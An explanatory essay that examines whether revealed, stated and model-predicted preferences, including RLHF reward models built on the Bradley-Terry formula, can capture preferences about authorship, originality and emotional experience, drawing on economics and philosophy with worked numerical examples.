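# Whether revealed and predicted preference models can capture subjective and experiential preferences

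## Revealed, stated and predicted preferences

A preference is a person's judgement, by her own standards, that one thing ranks above another. Nobody can observe this judgement directly. Economists infer it from what people choose, survey researchers ask about it, and AI developers train models to estimate it so that a chatbot or recommendation feed can offer what people would have picked. Economists developed their methods by studying ordinary purchases. Preferences about poems, songs and words of comfort are harder to measure, because people may care who made them, whether they are original and how it feels to receive them.

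Suppose a reader sees two short, unsigned poems and prefers poem A. She then learns that a language model wrote A and a person wrote B, and she now prefers B. A developer building a system to supply her with poems has to decide which preference it should learn. Her first preference rests on the words alone, while her second rests on more information, which normally counts in its favour. But prejudice against machines could produce the same switch.

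### Preferences inferred from choices

Economists long assumed that people choose whatever gives them the most pleasure. But nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so Vilfredo Pareto concluded that social scientists should limit themselves to rankings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further, proposing to "start anew" and define preference by choice, without mentioning mental states.

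A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses among the available options. In *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) give a price test in which a shopper who buys one basket of goods when another costs no more reveals a preference for the first. Suppose novels cost $10 and magazines $5, and she buys four novels and two magazines for $50. She could have bought two novels and five magazines for $45, so she has revealed a preference for the basket with more novels.

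Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires such choices to be consistent. If a person picks one basket when she could afford the other, she must not pick the other on another day when she could afford the first. If novels go up to $15 and magazines down to $4, the shopper can spend $50 on the magazine-heavy basket without breaking the axiom, since the novel-heavy one now costs $68. But if novels cost $6 and magazines $8, and she pays $52 for the magazine-heavy basket, she breaks the axiom because she could have bought the novel-heavy one for $40.

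Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite record of purchases passes a more general test of this sort, some utility function fits the record. A utility function is a rule that gives every basket a number, and it fits if the shopper never passed over a basket she could afford that had a higher number than the one she bought. The numbers rank baskets and do not measure pleasure. Economists estimate such functions from choices they have seen and use them to forecast choices they haven't, which is close to what AI developers do.

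The reader seems to violate the weak axiom, because she picked poem A once and poem B another time, though both were available each time. An economist can make her choices consistent by counting "poem B, by a person" and "poem B, author unknown" as two different goods. That seems reasonable, but it requires information about what she believed, which her choices alone do not provide. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, makes the general point with an example borrowed from the philosopher Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will probably predict Sam's next meal badly.

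Beck's argument is aimed at the view, which some economists defend, that preferences are only patterns in choice. It is a weaker objection to the techniques for recovering utility functions, which economists can use whatever they think preferences are. They can mostly ignore the problem when studying petrol, because buyers' beliefs about it hardly change from week to week, but not in the poem case, where only the belief changed.

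### Preferences that people state

The obvious remedy is to ask people what they want. A stated preference is one that a person expresses in words or ratings, such as in a survey or a written instruction. The reader can say that she wants poems by people, which her purchases would show less clearly. People can also state preferences about things they never get to choose, such as winning a particular lottery prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a researcher can treat such answers either as one more piece of behaviour or as reports from someone with privileged access to her own mind.

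People often do not act as they say. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) discusses this attitude-behaviour gap and notes that actions can mislead, because circumstances or a trade-off against another value may push people into behaviour that does not match what they care about. For example, a reader who says in a survey that she wants human poetry may have answered truthfully, even if she then reads machine-written poetry because it is free.

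The comparisons that AI developers collect are hard to classify as stated or revealed preferences. A paid rater clicks on the better of two answers, which looks like a choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) classes direct comparisons as stated preferences, whereas Li describes the field as working from revealed ones. "Stated" seems more accurate, because the rater gives up nothing by clicking and does not have to live with the answer afterwards, so the click is closer to an opinion than to a purchase. A reader who picks poem A to read aloud at her sister's wedding has done something different from a rater who picks it for a fee, though a dataset may record both in the same way.

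### Preferences that a model predicts

A predicted preference is a model's estimate of what a person would choose or approve, for options that nobody has asked her about. Preference learning means training a system on people's comparisons, ratings or behaviour so that its outputs suit them. Its standard form rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

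P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the scores are equal, the model predicts that A wins 50% of the time. If A's score is higher by 1, the prediction rises to 73%, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is about 1/1.37, or 0.73. A gap of 2 gives 88%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists have used the same formula, called binary logit, for decades, so the two traditions share mathematics as well as history.

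A reward model is trained on human comparisons to produce these scores. Developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer they prefer, and adjust the reward model to maximize the probability that the formula gives to the recorded preferences. They then have a language model write new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to produce more high-scoring answers. A penalty for moving too far from the original language model limits how much training can change the model to raise its scores.

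Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the reward as at best a proxy for the real objective. The penalty is there because a system that optimises a proxy too hard can get worse at what its developers wanted.

The formula also limits what a reward model can represent. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score per answer works only for preferences without cycles. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can fit those preferences. The scores also don't show whether people differ. A figure of 73% could mean that each person picks A about 73% of the time, or that 73% of people always pick A and the rest never do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that when people differ in this way,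 fitting one set of scores can amount to a hidden rule for weighing some people's wishes against others'.

The poems show a third limit, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose that readers pick A over B 70% of the time when they see no names, and B over A 70% of the time when they know who wrote which. A developer pools equal numbers of both kinds of comparison and trains a reward model on the text alone. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, so the model wrongly predicts a 50% split in both settings. If the input also includes what readers were told about authorship, the model can learn a gap of about 0.85 in A's favor without names and in B's favor with them, and so predict both settings correctly. This improvement requires only a record of what people knew when they chose. The developer must still decide which of the two situations the system should write for.

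### Provenance, creativity and emotional experience

Philosophers distinguish a total preference, which takes everything into account, from a partial preference, which concerns one aspect of the options. Someone may prefer one building design for its sustainability and another for its looks but still have to choose one, and an observer sees only that choice. Preferences about provenance, creativity and emotional experience are usually partial, so an observer has to infer them from choices that reflect total preferences.

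A thing's provenance is who or what made it, how, and with what intention. A buyer who wants a mug thrown by a potter, and would feel cheated by a factory copy she could not tell apart from it, has a preference about provenance. Such preferences are hard to infer from choices because the preferred feature need not be detectable in the object. If the seller hides the mug's origin, the buyer's choice reveals almost nothing about how much she cares about it. If the seller discloses the origin, her choice depends on whether she believes the label and on what else she infers from it about quality, price or the sort of person who buys such mugs.

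A preference for creativity is a preference for original work, and originality depends on how a poem relates to other poems, including those a particular reader has read. For example, a magazine editor who has read two hundred sonnets about autumn may want one that surprises her. A rater who sees only a single pair of texts may approve a metaphor that the editor has rejected forty times, and the comparison will still accurately record what the rater liked. A single choice also doesn't show whether the rater preferred the winning text because it was new or because it was easy to follow.

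Preferences about emotional experience concern how it feels to read, hear or be comforted by something. Lambert gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, suggests one quick run-through and gives the user permission to rest. Lambert uses the pair to explain what RLHF adds to a model's style, but it also shows why feelings are hard to infer from a choice. The person rating the replies is probably calm, and is guessing how they would feel to someone who is panicking. Even if the panicking user makes the choice herself, she does so before she knows whether the reply will help her sleep.

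### What "captured" can mean

People who argue about whether a model captures these kinds of preferences can mean different things by "captures". The most modest meaning is that the model predicts what a person will choose. Researchers can test this directly by holding back some of the recorded choices and checking how many the model gets right. The reward model that received the authorship statements passes this test in the poem case, at least for readers as a group.

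Identifying what the choice was for is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who picks a batch of wood over a crate of bricks. She may want to burn it, build with it or carve it, and an observer cannot tell what else would satisfy her without knowing which. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this holds quite generally, because people construct their preferences from reasons and values.

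At least three reasons could explain why the reader in the poem case switches to B. She may want a poem to be one person's attempt to tell another something. She may treat human authorship as a rough sign of quality because she has read a lot of bad machine-written poems. Or she may like A as much as before but be embarrassed to say so in front of the experimenter. These explanations fit the 70% equally well, but they call for different responses from a developer. A system that writes better poems can win her over if she treats authorship as a sign of quality, but if she wants to hear from another person, no poem the system writes will satisfy her, and it should find her one written by a human. Economists and statisticians use the term "identification problem" for the general difficulty of telling which explanation is right when the same data fit several.

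More data of the same kind does not always help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studied people who compared short stretches of behaviour, such as two partial routes through a task. Researchers had usually assumed that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward. The paper proposes instead that people prefer the stretch that departs less from the best possible decisions. It proves that if people choose this way, unlimited comparisons are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the one behind their choices. Under the usual assumption, this guarantee fails in several settings. The alternative also predicted real people's preferences better, so here a better account of why people choose improved the forecasts. But forecasts can be accurate without such an account, as with the poems.

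The third meaning is tracking how the result turns out for the person: how she experiences it, which economists call its experienced utility, or how she judges it on reflection. Philosophers describe a demanding version of that reflective judgment, called "ideally considered" preferences. These are the preferences a person would have after deliberating thoroughly and calmly, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Nobody has an easy way to work out what those would be for an actual person, but milder versions are feasible. For example, a researcher can go back to the reader after a month and ask how she judges the result.

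Suppose that by then she knows a stanza of poem A by heart and can't recall a line of B. The reward model predicted both of her choices correctly, but its training data didn't cover that month, so a system trained on her informed choices would keep sending her poems like B. Yet on reflection she might still stand by B, because she reads poetry to hear from other people, even if she remembers a machine's poem better. Her considered judgement would then conflict with her experience, which favours A, and the developer would have to choose between them as well.

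## What choices can show when value depends on who made a thing

As in the wasabi example, a choice depends on what a person believes as well as what she wants. This is a particular problem for provenance, because readers can't reliably tell from a poem's words who wrote it, and two people reading the same poem can believe different things about its author.

### Choices and beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has made this point into a general objection to revealed preference theory. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he calls the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommends abandoning it. He thinks economists were right to want testable theories but wrong to conclude that those theories must never mention subjective states.

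Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, describes two people who make the same choice but have opposite preferences. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli, but he goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. An observer could try to infer Tony's belief from his behaviour, but only by assuming what Tony prefers. Inferring his preference likewise requires assuming what he believes, so the observer can't infer either from behaviour alone.

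Choices can fail to show a preference about who made a thing in the same way. Suppose a shopper wants a birthday card with a verse written by a person, but believes that machines wrote every verse in the shop. She may buy the cheapest card. Her purchase then looks the same as that of someone who doesn't care who writes verses.

Choices also don't reveal preferences about things that people never get to choose, such as lottery prizes. In a game where one player moves first and the other then settles the outcome, the first player has to know which outcome she prefers, even though she never chooses between them. Similarly, a reader may want human poets to keep making a living, but no single purchase of hers will determine whether they do.

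### Outcomes and how they came about

In his 1997 article *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of describing what a person gets. A "culmination outcome" is only the end result, while a "comprehensive outcome" also includes how that result came about. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host put her in the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush to take it herself. An observer who records only where she sits might wrongly conclude that she prefers a less comfortable chair.

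Sen's example concerns the guest's own act of choosing, while provenance concerns what someone else did earlier, but his distinction between culmination and comprehensive outcomes covers both. A mug made by a potter and a perfect factory copy are the same culmination outcome but different comprehensive outcomes. A reward model that receives only the text of two poems can compare them only as culmination outcomes.

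The natural reply is to include the option's history in its description, as with the two versions of poem B. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's requirement that descriptions include "everything that matters to the agent". Under this requirement, a guest choosing a chair chooses between "taking the best chair for myself" and "leaving it for someone else".

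*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) builds its defence on this reply. Thoma concedes that economists need to know what people believe to say which options they are choosing between, and calls this a limited mentalism. But she argues that a preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described this way. On this account, Tony chooses Bella Napoli from a list that doesn't include Vesuvio, so his choice doesn't show how he ranks the two. A drawback is that Tony and Vincent no longer make the same choice, and nobody could tell this by watching them walk into the restaurant.

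Thoma makes a further argument in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. A woman drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent her choices as consistent, an economist has to describe the options in detail, for example as "tea before an important meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form attitudes towards options this specific before they choose. If they don't, the preferences in an economist's model are better understood as summaries of choices than as states of mind.

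Beck replies that economists can keep the advantages of Thoma's view without giving up mental states. They can define a mental state by what it does, such as leading someone to choose tea when she believes a meeting is coming, and leave the details to psychologists. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) also defends mental states, comparing preferences to electrons, which scientists treat as real though nobody observes them directly.

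Guala rejects both sides. He takes a preference to be a disposition to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs, and this disposition may have a different basis in a person than in a committee. On this view, choices are evidence of preferences, which is the moderate form of revealed preference that he thinks many economists have always held. He defends revealed preference more as a method than as a doctrine. Earlier, in *Are preferences for real?*, Guala (2012) warned that strict behaviourism may be the only defensible way to avoid unobservable entities altogether, but that it requires denying that preferences cause anything. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) is more willing to accept that consequence, and questions whether a good explanation of choices has to name their causes.

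Hausman and Thoma disagree about what a preference is, but on either view, an observer trying to learn what the reader wants has to know what the reader believed about the poems.

### Too many descriptions

A more practical problem with redescription is knowing where to stop. Suppose a man picks A over B on Monday, B over A on Tuesday and A over B on Wednesday. An economist can call the options "A on a Monday", "A on a Tuesday" and so on. No option now appears twice, so the man cannot violate the weak axiom. His choices have become consistent, but the economist can't use them to predict what he will pick on Thursday.

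Some philosophers would allow options to be redescribed as different only when the difference gives a person a reason to care. The day of the week usually gives no reason to prefer one poem to another, but authorship plausibly does. Applying this rule requires a judgement about which reasons are good, and that judgement doesn't come from the choices themselves.

Another way to limit redescription is to require that a feature affect many choices in the same way. If authorship adds a fixed amount to the value of every poem, an economist can estimate that amount from choices among some poems and use it to predict choices among others. The prediction can be wrong, so the redescription has some testable content.

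### A worked example

Suppose that a poem's value to a reader is

value = quality + h × (her belief that a human made it)

where the belief runs from 0 (certainly a machine) to 1 (certainly a human), and h measures how much human authorship matters to her. Let h be 2. A machine wrote poem A, which has a quality of 5, and a person wrote poem B, which has a quality of 4. The Bradley-Terry formula turns differences in value into probabilities.

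| What readers know | Value of A | Value of B | Readers choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about authorship (belief 0.5 for both) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 73% |
| Who wrote each poem | 5 + 0 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 27% |
| Equal mix of both settings, labels not recorded | – | – | 50% |

Pooling the choices and leaving out the labels again makes readers look indifferent, but only because blind and labelled comparisons are equally common. If four fifths of the comparisons are blind, readers choose A 64% of the time and the model gives A a lead of 0.57. A developer could therefore reverse the apparent preference by changing how many raters see the labels, even if what readers want stays the same. Pooling people with different tastes causes a similar problem, but here everyone has the same taste.

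Researchers can recover h by showing readers the same poem under both labels. Suppose readers compare A with a third poem, C, which they value at 6 in both settings. When A is labeled as machine-written, it is worth 5 to readers, and they choose it over C 27% of the time. When it is labeled as human-written, it is worth 7, and they choose it 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, these rates correspond to gaps of −1 and +1. The words of A are the same in both cases, so the difference of 2 between the gaps is due to the label and equals h. Experiments that change only the label use this design.

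New poems can also test the estimate. If h is 2, a person's poem of quality 5 is worth 7 when honestly labeled, and a machine's poem of quality 6.5 is worth 6.5. The model predicts that 62% of readers will choose the person's poem. If only 40% do, then either the quality estimates are wrong or authorship doesn't add the same amount to every poem.

But the calculation assumes that readers fully believe the labels. If a reader has h = 4 and her belief moves only from 0.25 to 0.75, the value she places on A also rises by 2 when it is labeled "human". Her choices shift as much as those of a trusting reader with h = 2. The experiment therefore measures h multiplied by the change in belief, which illustrates Hausman's objection numerically.

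Blind comparisons have the same weakness, because readers guess who wrote each text. Suppose they give A a 30% chance of being written by a human and B a 70% chance. A is then worth 5.6 and B 5.4, and readers choose A only 55% of the time. An analyst who assumes that readers didn't guess will estimate the quality gap as 0.2 instead of 1, and h as 1.2 instead of 2.

Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring beliefs separately, for example by paying readers for correctly guessing who wrote each poem. This works if readers want the money and don't mind how they earn it. That is itself an assumption about preferences, but it seems fairly safe, and much safer than assuming that everybody believes the label.

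Even a perfect measurement of belief would leave some doubt about h. If the word "human" makes people read more patiently and find more in the lines, then part of the 2 comes from higher perceived quality. The experiment would show how much the label affects choices, but not how much of that effect comes from wanting a human author.

### Caring about the belief and caring about the fact

The formula gives value to a reader's belief that a person wrote the poem. Many people would say they care instead about whether a person actually wrote it. Their choices are poor evidence of which of the two they value.

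Two buyers, Ana and Ben, both have an h of 2. Ana wants to believe that a person wrote her poem, while Ben wants a person to have actually written his. If Ben assigns probability p to a poem being human-made, its expected value to him is quality + 2 × p. Ana's formula gives the same number, so they make the same choices at every price and under every label.

Suppose a seller offers Ana and Ben A, honestly labelled as machine-made, and B, which he falsely says a person wrote. Both expect 5 from A and 6 from B, so both buy B. Ana still gets 6, because she believes the label. Ben gets only 4, less than the 5 he would have got from A. As long as nobody tells him about the lie, he gives the seller the same rating as Ana and buys from him again, just as he would if the label were true.

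The difference matters to anyone who supplies poems. If customers are like Ana, the most valuable offer is A with a false label saying a person wrote it, which is worth 7 to them. If they are like Ben, A is worth 5 to them under any label, less than the 6 they get from an honestly labelled poem of quality 4 by a person. A developer who trains a system on either group's choices gets the same data, and nothing in it counts against using the false label.

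### The experience machine

A well-known philosophical thought experiment tests whether people care about facts apart from beliefs. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine a machine that would give them any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing that everything was really happening. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in because they want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. Since the machine would supply all the right beliefs, a refusal suggests that people also care about the facts.

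People might refuse for other reasons, such as a reluctance to leave the life they know. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would disconnect. When he told them that in reality they were prisoners, 87% chose to stay, compared with 50% when he told them they were rich artists living in Monaco and 46% when he told them nothing about their real lives.

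If only experience mattered, so many people probably wouldn't have given up a life they were enjoying for one they knew nothing about. Most people would have accepted prison if reality mattered to them above everything else. The answers are consistent with people weighing a preference for reality against other things, as the formula does with h. They are also consistent with people being attached to the life they already have, which would explain why half of them turned down Monaco.

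Dan Weijers tried to remove this attachment in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2014). In his version of Nozick's original story, 84% of students refused to plug in. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and now had to choose between the machine and reality. A small majority favoured the machine. This suggests that much of the refusal in Nozick's story probably comes from a bias towards the status quo or from worries about the machine itself. A sizeable minority still favoured reality, even though the stranger had no familiar life to protect.

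These surveys are decent evidence that some people care about what is true, apart from what they believe, but weak evidence of how many do or how strongly. The answers are stated preferences about a bizarre situation, and the figures change a lot when the story changes. The stories also concern a whole life, and someone who would stay in the machine to avoid prison could still want a real person to have written her wedding poem.

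### Paying for verification

A more practical reply is that people who care only about their beliefs would have no reason to check them. Buyers who pay for a certificate or an expert's opinion seem to show that they want the truth. We can also use Ana and Ben to test this reply.

Suppose a reader values a poem at its quality, plus 2 if a person wrote it. They can choose poem A, which they know a machine wrote and which is worth 5 to them, or an unsigned poem of quality 4 that has a 50% chance of being human-made. The unsigned poem has an expected value of 4 + 2 × 0.5 = 5, so they are indifferent. Now an expert offers to find out who wrote the unsigned poem before they choose. Half the time, the expert will say that a person did, and the reader will take that poem, which is then worth 6. Otherwise, they will take A. The average value is 5.5, so the check is worth 0.5 to the reader.

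This calculation is the same for Ben and Ana. Ben pays because the check helps him get a poem by a person. Ana pays because she can't become certain just by wishing, but an expert's opinion would convince her. Paying for verification therefore shows that people care about authorship in some way, but it doesn't show that they care about who actually wrote the poem. A buyer might also want the certificate to show her friends or to get a better price when she sells.

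People's choices after a purchase may reveal more. Suppose Ana owns a poem that she is 80% sure a person wrote. Mild doubt hardly bothers her, so she gets 1.9 of the possible 2 from her belief. A check would leave her with 2 if it confirmed her belief and 0 if it didn't, averaging 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so she would refuse it even if it were free. Ben, who cares about the fact, doesn't have this reason to refuse, because the check can't change who wrote the poem. Refusing free information is therefore better evidence of caring about belief than paying for information is of caring about fact.

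To find positive evidence that Ben cares about the fact, a researcher would need to offer him the belief without the fact. For example, she could offer him a small version of the experience machine, a cheap pill that would make him certain a person wrote his poem and then make him forget taking it. Ana would take the pill, but Ben would pay more for a poem that a person actually wrote. Nobody can sell such a pill, so the researcher has to ask Ben what he would do, which gives her only a stated preference.

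That is no reason to ignore what he says. People often say they want the real thing, and believing them seems simpler than supposing they only want to be convinced they have it. But favoring the simpler explanation helps less than it seems to when people may also be making mistakes.

### Preferences and mistakes

Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if an observer knew what the chooser believed. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) supports a version of this claim with a mathematical result. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, neither of which can be observed. The reward function, R, scores how much she wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns R into behaviour and includes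 all her skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R).

They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help. They then prove that any reward function fits her behaviour given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour regardless. They also show that however an AI system chooses to act on her behalf, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

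The worked example has a less artificial case of the same problem. The reader may want both quality and human authorship, and usually pick the poem that gives her more of what she wants. Or she may want only quality, but be prejudiced against machines and mistakenly add 2 to the quality of anything with a human label. Both accounts predict the same choices for every pair of poems and every label, but a developer who wants to serve her should offer her the person's poem if the first is right and A if the second is.

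Preferring the simpler account doesn't settle what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the reward function and the planner. By that measure, some absurd accounts are extremely simple. A person might want nothing and act by rote. She might want exactly the actions she performs and always succeed, or want to avoid exactly those actions and always fail. Each account needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

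The result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the right answer a very short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that accounts people would find sensible are longer than the absurd ones. A sensible account has to include the strength of every bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

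A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they like the products. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same framework to define manipulation, saying that a system overrides someone's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour scores poorly by that function. A false label does this to Ben, who takes a poem worth 4 to him over one worth 5, but not to Ana. The definition is therefore useful only to someone who already knows whether the customer is Ana or Ben.

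### Assumptions that restore identification

An observer can learn preferences from behaviour only by making assumptions about how people choose or what they are likely to want. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they include a view of what counts as a mistake.

The classical revealed preference approach assumes that people choose what they most prefer. This makes preferences easy to infer, but it treats every mistake as something the person wanted. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people make random errors, and make more of them when two options are close in value. It doesn't allow for systematic errors, so if a label pushes thousands of readers in the same direction, the resulting estimate of what they want includes that push. The estimate of h in the worked example was an estimate of a preference only on the assumption that there were no systematic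 errors. The guarantee in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that unlimited comparisons recover an equivalent reward function also depends on a particular account of how people choose.

Researchers can also build specific biases into the planner, such as overweighting immediate rewards, and estimate the preferences and the bias together. This helps when they already know which bias to look for and can specify how it works. But it is unclear whether the effect of a provenance label is a bias.

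How a person reaches a decision provides a different kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she stays in and they compare cards. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. If an observer could see that she used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, the first explanation would be much more likely. In the poem case, a researcher might check whether readers who reject poem A had read it closely before they saw the label. That would be suggestive, but someone who wants to hear from a person has no need to read a machine's poem closely.

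In ordinary life, people would learn what Alice wants by watching how she treats Bob elsewhere and asking her friends. A follow-up post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, points out that this relies on shared assumptions about human beings. Most people agree, for instance, on when someone is angry and that being drunk makes people less rational. The post therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice" and proposes that AI systems learn these assumptions. A commenter objected that the methods people use to work out each other's preferences are as hard to identify as the preferences themselves. The author agreed that identifying the methods was no easier, but thought that looking inside the process, as with Alice, could solve both problems.

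Shared assumptions work best where people agree about what counts as a mistake. Hardly anyone thinks a social security number should affect the price of chocolate, so developers can safely treat that effect as an error. But people disagree about whether authorship should affect the value of a poem, and a developer takes a side in that disagreement by classing the effect of an authorship label as either prejudice or preference.

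The developer could let the reader decide by showing her that the label changed her choice and asking whether she stands by it. He would have a reason to discount the label if she says she would rather judge the lines alone, and a reason to respect it if she says that hearing from a person was the point. But her answer may not be stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which some participants changed their minds about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational after Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one of the answers.

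## Whether anyone can prefer an experience they have not had

In the examples so far, the reader had read both poems before choosing between them. But people usually buy a novel before they read it, and ask a friend or a chatbot for comfort before they know whether it will help. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that when an experience is new enough, nobody can rationally choose it for how it will feel. If she is right, such a choice can't reveal a preference about the feeling, because the person has no basis for one.

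### Tasting durian for the first time

Paul set out the argument in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, where one of her examples is durian, a strong-smelling Asian fruit. Suppose Ruth has never eaten durian or anything like it, and is deciding whether to buy one purely for the taste. To follow decision theory, she would give each possible outcome a value, multiply it by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the highest total. But the value of eating durian depends on how it tastes to her, which she can't know until she eats some. So she has no basis for giving it even an approximate value, and can't do the calculation. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul describes this as a hole in the model where the value of the experience would normally go.

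*Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that a person can know what an experience is like only if she has had it. The second is that she can estimate an experience's value to her only if she knows what it is like.

Paul supports the first premise with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul adds that Mary couldn't have known beforehand whether red would delight or frighten her.

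Paul argues that even if Ruth lists the outcomes as "durian tastes delicious" and "durian tastes disgusting", she would still need to know how intense each would be, which she can learn only from experience. A cautious rule such as "choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad" doesn't avoid the problem, because it requires a value for the worst outcome. Ruth might guess the right value, but Paul would call that luck.

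The argument applies only when people choose something for how it feels. Ruth could still rationally buy a durian as a present or to win a bet. Paul is also more concerned with large decisions, such as having a child, which change what people care about as well as what they know. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), she suggests that new foods and new kinds of books may be trivial cases, because people can try them and move on. But people who sell or recommend things mostly deal with cases like these.

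Many critics reject the first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a person who has eaten green and red grapes and can reasonably guess what a yellow one will be like. Paul replies that if earlier experiences tell someone enough, the new one isn't transformative for her. This saves the argument but narrows its scope. A magazine editor who has read two hundred sonnets about autumn has a fair idea of what the next will be like, but someone who has read only birthday-card verse may have little idea how a long elegy will affect her.

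### What other people's reports can settle

Other critics reject the second premise and say that people can know what an experience is worth without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe. It seems rational to look inside.

Reports about durian are more mixed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes two from Paul's book, that it smells like dead rats and that people either love it or despise it. But Ruth can still use such reports if enough people put a number on their experience. Suppose 100 people with similar tastes to hers have tried durian, and that 0 is the value of going without. Sixty report a value of +4 and forty report −3. The expected value is

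0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × (−3) = 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2

If Ruth wants to maximize expected value and the reports are a good guide to her own reaction, she should buy a durian if the price is worth less than 1.2 to her. A shopkeeper can also predict that about 60% of customers like Ruth will enjoy it.

But Ruth can't tell from the figure which group she will be in, and nobody in the survey had an experience worth 1.2. The figure also depends on which people count as similar to her. Suppose 20 of the 100 hate blue cheese, and only two of those 20 liked durian. If Ruth hates blue cheese too, her expected value is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.3, and she should not try durian. The philosopher Sarah Moss uses this kind of problem to defend Paul. Moss argues that if people can't rule out belonging to some unusual group, they don't even know the probability that they will enjoy an experience.

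The calculation also assumes that everybody uses the numbers the same way. If the sixty enthusiasts exaggerate, and their +4 equals +2 on the others' scale, the expected value falls to zero.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, gives the general method behind such calculations. He treats ignorance of one's own utilities as ordinary uncertainty about the world. Ruth treats "durian is worth +4 to me" and "durian is worth −3 to me" as two possible facts about herself and assigns each a probability based on her evidence. She can do this without knowing what an experience worth +4 would be like, because the possible values are only numbers.

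Paul thinks this leaves out the character of the experience and the authenticity of the choice. A prospective parent may know how likely she is to feel a certain amount of joy and stress without knowing what being a parent would be like, which is what she wanted to base her decision on. Paul also wants people to make important choices by assessing their own preferences from their own point of view, and she compares relying on statistics about others to following a moral code one doesn't share.

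Pettigrew denies that consulting a survey is like deferring to a moral code, which requires someone to set his own values aside. A person who reads a survey is trying to find out what his own values will be. In Pettigrew's example, 70% of people in a survey give parenthood a high value, so he assigns a 70% probability that he will too. If he then learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from his in every other area of life, he would abandon the estimate.

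Pettigrew seems right that Ruth can choose rationally, especially when she risks only an unpleasant mouthful. But on his account, the number she uses before tasting durian is a forecast of her preference, much like the one a predictive model would make. If she buys a durian because of the survey, her purchase reflects her trust in the survey as well as what she wants. An observer who concludes from this that she likes durian makes the same sort of mistake as one who concludes that Tony prefers Bella Napoli.

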